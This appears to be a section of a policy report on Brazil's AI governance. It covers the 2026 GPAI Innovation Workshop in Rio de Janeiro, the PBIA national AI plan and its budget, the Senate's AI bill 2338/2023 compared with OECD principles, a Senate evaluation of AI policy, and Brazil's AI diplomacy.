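GPAI's support centres run an annual Innovation Workshop, at which experts and officials work in teams to propose new projects. CEIMIA suggested the idea, and the first workshop took place in Montreal in September 2023. The 80 participants agreed on the most important problems, then designed possible solutions and produced 44 proposals. GPAI included five future projects from the workshop in its plan for 2024, but member governments would have had to provide extra money for them. Later workshops took place in Paris in 2024 and Tokyo in 2025.

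The fourth workshop, on 19 and 20 May 2026, was the first in Latin America. It took place at the Brazilian Center for Research in Physics (CBPF), another institution of the science ministry. IIA-LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026) reports about 60 international experts and says that 27 Brazilian researchers and experts participated. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) reports a total of 75 people from more than fifteen countries. IIA-LNCC's figure of about 60 may be an earlier estimate, because it also used that figure to advertise the event. On either count, the workshop was much smaller than the one in Tokyo, which drew more than 170 people.

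IIA-LNCC and CEIMIA also described their roles differently. IIA-LNCC said it had organised the event locally with MCTI, and that Porto and Cristina Shimoda, the ministry's general co-ordinator for digital transformation, were in charge. CEIMIA called itself the lead organiser, working at MCTI's invitation with the centres in Paris and Tokyo. These accounts are compatible if the Brazilians handled the local arrangements and CEIMIA led the overall programme. Brazilian companies and institutes, including the computer maker Positivo Tecnologia, supported the event.

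The participants discussed four themes:

- AI literacy, including how people can take an informed part in decisions about AI
- ways for countries to co-operate on AI governance
- the use of AI to turn local knowledge into discoveries of wider value
- cultural and linguistic diversity in the training of AI systems

The themes on governance and on cultural diversity closely resemble two from Tokyo the year before. CEIMIA wrote that the Rio topics reflected Canadian priorities, including parts of Canada's forthcoming AI strategy. The themes are therefore not evidence that Brazil influenced the agenda, though it may well have.

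IIA-LNCC called the workshop GPAI's annual meeting, which overstates its status. Governments take GPAI's formal decisions in the Council and the Plenary. The OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* describes the Tokyo workshop as a "GPAI-associated project". The OECD uses this label for the three centres' exploratory work, as distinct from policy projects that the members approve by consensus. CEIMIA used the same label for the workshop in Rio. IIA-LNCC's *About the Workshop* presented this independence as an advantage, arguing that it preserved the experts' speed and intellectual freedom after the merger with the more bureaucratic OECD.

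The institute also claimed that the workshop had strengthened Brazil's leadership in global discussions of AI, and that the choice of Brazil as host reflected growing international recognition. There is little outside support for either claim. CEIMIA mentioned the ministry's invitation but made no such claims about Brazil, and its director spoke of consolidating Canada's leadership in responsible AI. Other countries have chaired GPAI's Council since the merger: Serbia and Slovakia for 2025, then Singapore and South Korea, which led the February 2026 meeting, according to GPAI (2026). Hosting the workshop did show that MCTI was willing to put staff and facilities into the partnership, which its 2021 strategy had not mentioned.

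CEIMIA said the ideas from Rio would feed into projects at the three centres. IIA-LNCC planned to publish the results as a PDF, but in May 2026 its website still showed only "Coming Soon". In the accounts they published in the two weeks after the workshop, neither organisation named a project that had come out of it.

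## How far the commitments shaped the later plan, the AI bill and diplomacy

By the time of the Rio workshop, the government had followed its 2021 strategy with an AI plan that had a budget, the PBIA, and the Senate had passed a bill to regulate AI, Bill 2338/2023. The OECD's influence is visible in the bill's definition of AI and in several of its principles, but much less visible in the plan. There is no sign that GPAI influenced either text.

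The best evidence of influence would be a citation of the OECD or GPAI, or wording that does not appear in other likely sources. Those sources are mainly the EU's AI Act of 2024, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD.

### The AI plan

The plan began on 7 March 2024, when President Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology (CCT), an advisory body he chairs, for a national AI plan. Jornal da Chapada (2024) reported that he wanted a "genuinely Guarani" policy, meaning a home-grown one; the Guarani are an Indigenous people. The council collected more than 300 proposals from its members and held six workshops with about 300 participants. It discussed the result, CCT's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), on 29 July. MCTI published the final version in 2025.

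The main chapters of MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025) cite the OECD only for the finding that few companies had adopted AI, mostly large ones in certain sectors. The bibliography lists three OECD works, including a 2023 report on how countries had put the OECD AI Principles into practice. The ministry therefore knew of the principles, but it did not present them as the basis of this plan, although it had done so for the EBIA. The main chapters, the actions on regulation and governance, and the list of abbreviations do not mention GPAI.

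The wording is a little closer to the OECD's than the citations suggest. In July 2024 CCT defined AI as systems that learn from a large volume of data and produce predictions, classifications, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical and virtual environments. The second half of that definition is nearly the OECD's. In the final version MCTI added that AI systems have varying degrees of autonomy and pursue "explicitly or implicitly defined objectives", which matches the OECD's change of November 2023. But the EU used almost the same language in its AI Act, so the ministry could have taken it from there. The emphasis on large volumes of data is in neither text, and MCTI weakened it with a footnote saying that AI does not require them.

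The ministry based the plan on five pillars of its own. AI should be centred on people; directed at social, environmental and economic problems; founded on national sovereignty and the right to development; transparent and traceable; and globally co-operative on fair terms. Most of these overlap with the OECD principles, but the sovereignty pillar has no counterpart there. The ministry also listed five "typical principles" of responsible AI: fairness, transparency, reliability, privacy and security, and inclusion. That list looks more like the one Microsoft publishes for its own products than the OECD's. It leaves out accountability, which the ministry covered under the transparency pillar.

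The plan's 54 long-term actions fall under five axes. Separate short-term projects, in areas such as health and farming, account for the remaining R$435 million, or 1.9% of the total.

| Axis of the PBIA | Planned investment, 2024–2028 | Share of total | Nearest OECD recommendation to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25.1% | Investment in research; digital ecosystem |
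| Diffusion, training and qualification | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% | Human capacity and the labour market |
| Improving public services | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% | Digital ecosystem, for data sharing only |
| Business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% | Policy environment, for moving AI into use |
| Regulation and governance | R$103.25 million | 0.4% | Policy environment; international co-operation |

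Regulation and governance receive R$103.25 million, about 0.45% of the plan's R$23.03 billion. This share is a poor measure of how closely the plan follows the OECD's advice, because the OECD also asks governments to pay for research, computing infrastructure and training, which cost far more than guidelines and studies. According to a budget table on gov.br, the government's website, the governance actions include R$40 million for a national centre on algorithmic transparency, R$12 million for an observatory that tracks AI in Brazil, and R$0.5 million for guides to responsible AI. MCTI wants the guides to adapt "global standards to the Brazilian reality", but it does not say which standards.

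Brazilian industrial policy explains the plan's allocation of money better than the Recommendation does. The same table on gov.br lists R$9.1 billion, nearly 40% of the plan, for a single action, which funds AI projects that serve the goals of the government's industrial programme, New Brazil Industry. CCT expected R$12.72 billion of the total to come from credit rather than ordinary public spending, and the R$2.9 billion from the ordinary federal budget still needed confirmation each year.

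### The turn to sovereignty

In 2021 MCTI presented AI largely as a technology to adopt responsibly, but in the PBIA it also presented AI as something Brazil should be able to build for itself. The plan includes a national cloud for government data, language models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese, and one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. One reason MCTI gave was dependence on foreign hardware. It also wanted Brazil to guard against "technological curtailment measures", which presumably means other countries cutting off access.

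The OECD had not asked for any of this. The more likely causes are the change of government in 2023, the rapid spread of generative AI from late 2022, and the amounts other countries were spending. CCT opened its proposal by comparing public investments, including R$14 billion in France and R$29 billion in Germany, and described a race for leadership with geopolitical effects.

Technological sovereignty is compatible with the OECD principles. A government can build its own supercomputer and still require transparent and accountable systems, and the OECD added computing infrastructure to its advice in 2024. The PBIA is also less self-sufficient than its language suggests. One of its short-term projects pays for GitHub Copilot, an American programming assistant, for developers at the state bank Caixa Econômica Federal.

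IIA-LNCC, the institute that takes part in GPAI for Brazil, emphasised the plan's national side too. In a short notice, *Final Version* (2025), it praised solutions that suited Brazilian needs and avoided "dependence on foreign technologies", but did not connect the plan to its own work in GPAI.

### From Bill 21/2020 to Bill 2338/2023

Congress had started work on an AI law before MCTI finished the EBIA. Bill 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, would have set out general principles and guidelines. The version that the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021 described AI systems as working towards objectives defined by humans, as the OECD had in 2019. In the Senate, a temporary committee considered the bill together with several later ones. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, recommended in his July 2024 opinion, *Complementação de Voto*, that Bill 21/2020 be set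 aside in favour of Bill 2338/2023, introduced by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco.

Gomes revised the newer bill again in late 2024, shortly before the Senate voted. The details that follow come from this revision, which senators could still change before passing it. Gomes defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, with different degrees of autonomy and for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from the information it receives how to generate results. These include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence the "virtual, physical or real environment".

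This is the OECD definition of 2023 with small changes. The EU AI Act has nearly the same definition and, like Gomes's version, mentions autonomy within the main sentence. The last phrase suggests that the OECD's older text also played a part. The 2019 text referred to "real or virtual" environments, the 2023 text changed "real" to "physical", and the Brazilian bill uses both "real" and "physical". The definition originated at the OECD, whether it reached the bill directly or through the EU Act. Gomes also defended its breadth, rejecting an amendment that would have limited the law to models too complex for anyone to analyse, because it would have excluded too many systems.

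The bill has 17 principles. The table compares them with the OECD's five, and also draws on the bill's separate list of "foundations".

| OECD principle of 2019 | Closest wording in the bill | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | The same phrase, with the protection of work and workers added | None as close, apart from the G20 principles drawn from the OECD's |
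| Human-centred values and fairness | "Centrality of the human person"; human rights and democratic values; justice, equity and inclusion | UNESCO; the LGPD, for the ban on "unlawful or abusive" discrimination |
| Transparency and explainability | The same phrase, subject to trade secrets | UNESCO; the LGPD, for the exception for trade secrets |
| Robustness, security and safety | Reliability and robustness; prevention of risks and harm | EU AI Act; the LGPD, for prevention |
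| Accountability | Accountability, liability and full compensation for damage | The LGPD; Brazilian civil and consumer law |

The first row is the best evidence of borrowing, because the bill repeats an unusual combination of three aims in the same order. The wording began with the OECD, though it may have reached the Senate through the G20 or the EBIA. The other rows are weaker evidence, and much of the bill's remaining language comes from elsewhere. Its foundations include "informational self-determination" and free enterprise, as the LGPD's do, and its principle of proportionality and avoiding harm resembles UNESCO's.

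Gomes did not cite the OECD in either opinion when he explained his changes. In the later one, he referred to the G20 leaders' declaration of November 2024 and to guidelines from the UN's high-level advisory body on AI. By then the borrowed wording was common in international texts, and senators may no longer have associated it with the OECD.

### What the bill adds to the principles

The bill would turn part of the OECD's voluntary principles into law, with stricter duties for more dangerous systems. It bans systems of "excessive risk" outright. In Gomes's text these include:

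- systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause harm
- systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict crime
- illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities
- autonomous weapons
- systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as criminal investigations approved by a judge and searches for missing people

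The bill would give everyone affected by an AI system the right to know they were dealing with one, the right to privacy and the right to protection from unlawful discrimination. For high-risk systems, people could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review the decision. They could defend these rights before a regulator or in court. The right to a review would go further than the LGPD's because it would also cover high-risk systems that only recommend or predict.

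The ban on some uses and the stricter rules for high-risk systems are much closer to the EU AI Act than to the OECD text, which has no risk tiers or prohibitions. Gomes nevertheless wrote that his revision moved away from the EU's "precautionary" approach, which he described as static and disproportionate. His revision did lighten the bill's duties. He made a developer's first assessment of a system's risk voluntary, though regulators could still demand one. He also exempted research and testing before a product reached the market, except for tests in real conditions, and left much of the high-risk category for regulators to adjust later.

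The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after receiving almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). It sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reported that a special committee of the Chamber then held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September. The government later added a companion bill to create the national system that would supervise AI, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

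On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on the AI bill and said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, 2026, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). An agreement matters because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. The borrowed definition and principles have no legal force until both houses approve a text and Brazil's president signs it.

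### The Senate's evaluation of AI policy

In December 2025 the Senate's science committee published an evaluation of the EBIA and the PBIA as a single national policy. The rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, had issued the EBIA as science minister. Pontes (2025), in *Plano de Trabalho*, used nine criteria from a Senate guide to policy evaluation and drew on official documents and public hearings held that year.

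He credited the EBIA with following good international practice, "especially" the OECD's guidelines for trustworthy AI, in its ethical principles and its attention to rights, safety and innovation. Under the same criterion, however, he found no record that the government had compared options or explained why it preferred some measures to others.

Pontes judged that the policy partly met eight criteria and did not adequately meet the ninth, risk management. The government had no quantified targets with deadlines, no regular set of indicators, no formal allocation of responsibilities and no public account linking spending to results. The federal audit court had found much the same faults in the EBIA in 2022, and they remained three years later despite a new plan.

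As the former minister, Pontes had an interest in praising the EBIA, so his criticisms of it are more credible than his compliments. Although he opposed the government behind the PBIA, he wrote in his evaluation that the plan had a more practical diagnosis and a clearer link between investments and expected products than his own strategy.

His finding on targets is too broad in one respect. CCT's July 2024 proposal gave measurable goals for some short-term projects, such as introducing a diagnostic system in five pilot hospitals in the first year and 20 in the second. The finding fits the long-term actions better. MCTI promised measurable goals with deadlines for these too, but its entries for the governance actions give only a problem and its "expected impacts".

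Pontes called for a public set of indicators, several years of guaranteed funding for the applied AI centres, and more training outside the richer south and south-east. He also proposed rules for auditing algorithms, incentives for companies that meet ethical standards, and a permanent co-ordinating body. The government had already gone some way towards creating such a body. MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, a presentation to the Chamber in August 2025, describes a working group of 15 public bodies that must report on the PBIA every year. Pontes objected that such groups had no clear power to settle disputes or direct other ministries.

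Pontes suggested the European Commission's AI Watch and Stanford University's AI Index as models for monitoring AI policy. He did not suggest the OECD's policy database, to which Brazil can already report its initiatives, or mention GPAI.

Pontes also said it was urgent to pass Bill 2338/2023, a change from the caution about regulation in his ministry's 2021 strategy. During the Senate debate he had tried to loosen the bill. In July 2024 Gomes rejected his amendments on the rights of people affected by AI, impact assessments and liability for damage. Later that year Gomes accepted one of Pontes's amendments, which spared companies from having to appoint an AI governance officer.

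### The G20, BRICS and the United Nations

Brazil's diplomacy on AI became more visible in 2024 and 2025, mostly outside the OECD. Brazil held the G20 presidency in 2024 and chaired BRICS in 2025. Lula told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that governments should manage AI together, with every state taking part. BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 and issued a statement on AI governance that gave the United Nations the central role.

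The same concerns appear in domestic policy. Gomes wrote that the G20 leaders had stressed the need for regulation so that the Global South would share in AI's benefits as well as its risks. He also based a proposed committee of AI experts on the UN advisory body's guidelines. In the PBIA, MCTI aimed to make Brazil the "main spokesperson for the Global South" on AI governance and hoped that other developing countries would adopt its regulatory model.

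One reading is that Brazil was moving away from the OECD. The government had let its membership application stall, and it sent its ambassador in Belgrade instead of the science minister to the GPAI Council there. It also had a practical reason to prefer the UN, since it is a full member there but not at the OECD.

Brazil's actions fit better with the view that it was working in several forums at once. In December 2024, a month after the G20 summit, it accepted the OECD's recommendation on information integrity. LNCC continued its GPAI project on generative AI and work, and MCTI helped bring the GPAI workshop to Rio ten months after the BRICS leaders met there. MCTI had already recommended closer co-operation on AI with BRICS members in the 2021 strategy.

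The forums also overlap. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, and India belongs to both BRICS and GPAI. Brazil's priorities did change, as Lula focused on the UN and BRICS while officials and researchers kept working with the OECD and GPAI. The PBIA allows for both because its last action, number 54, doesn't specify a forum. Under that action, MCTI plans a network of researchers and technical staff to strengthen Brazil's part in international debates on AI.
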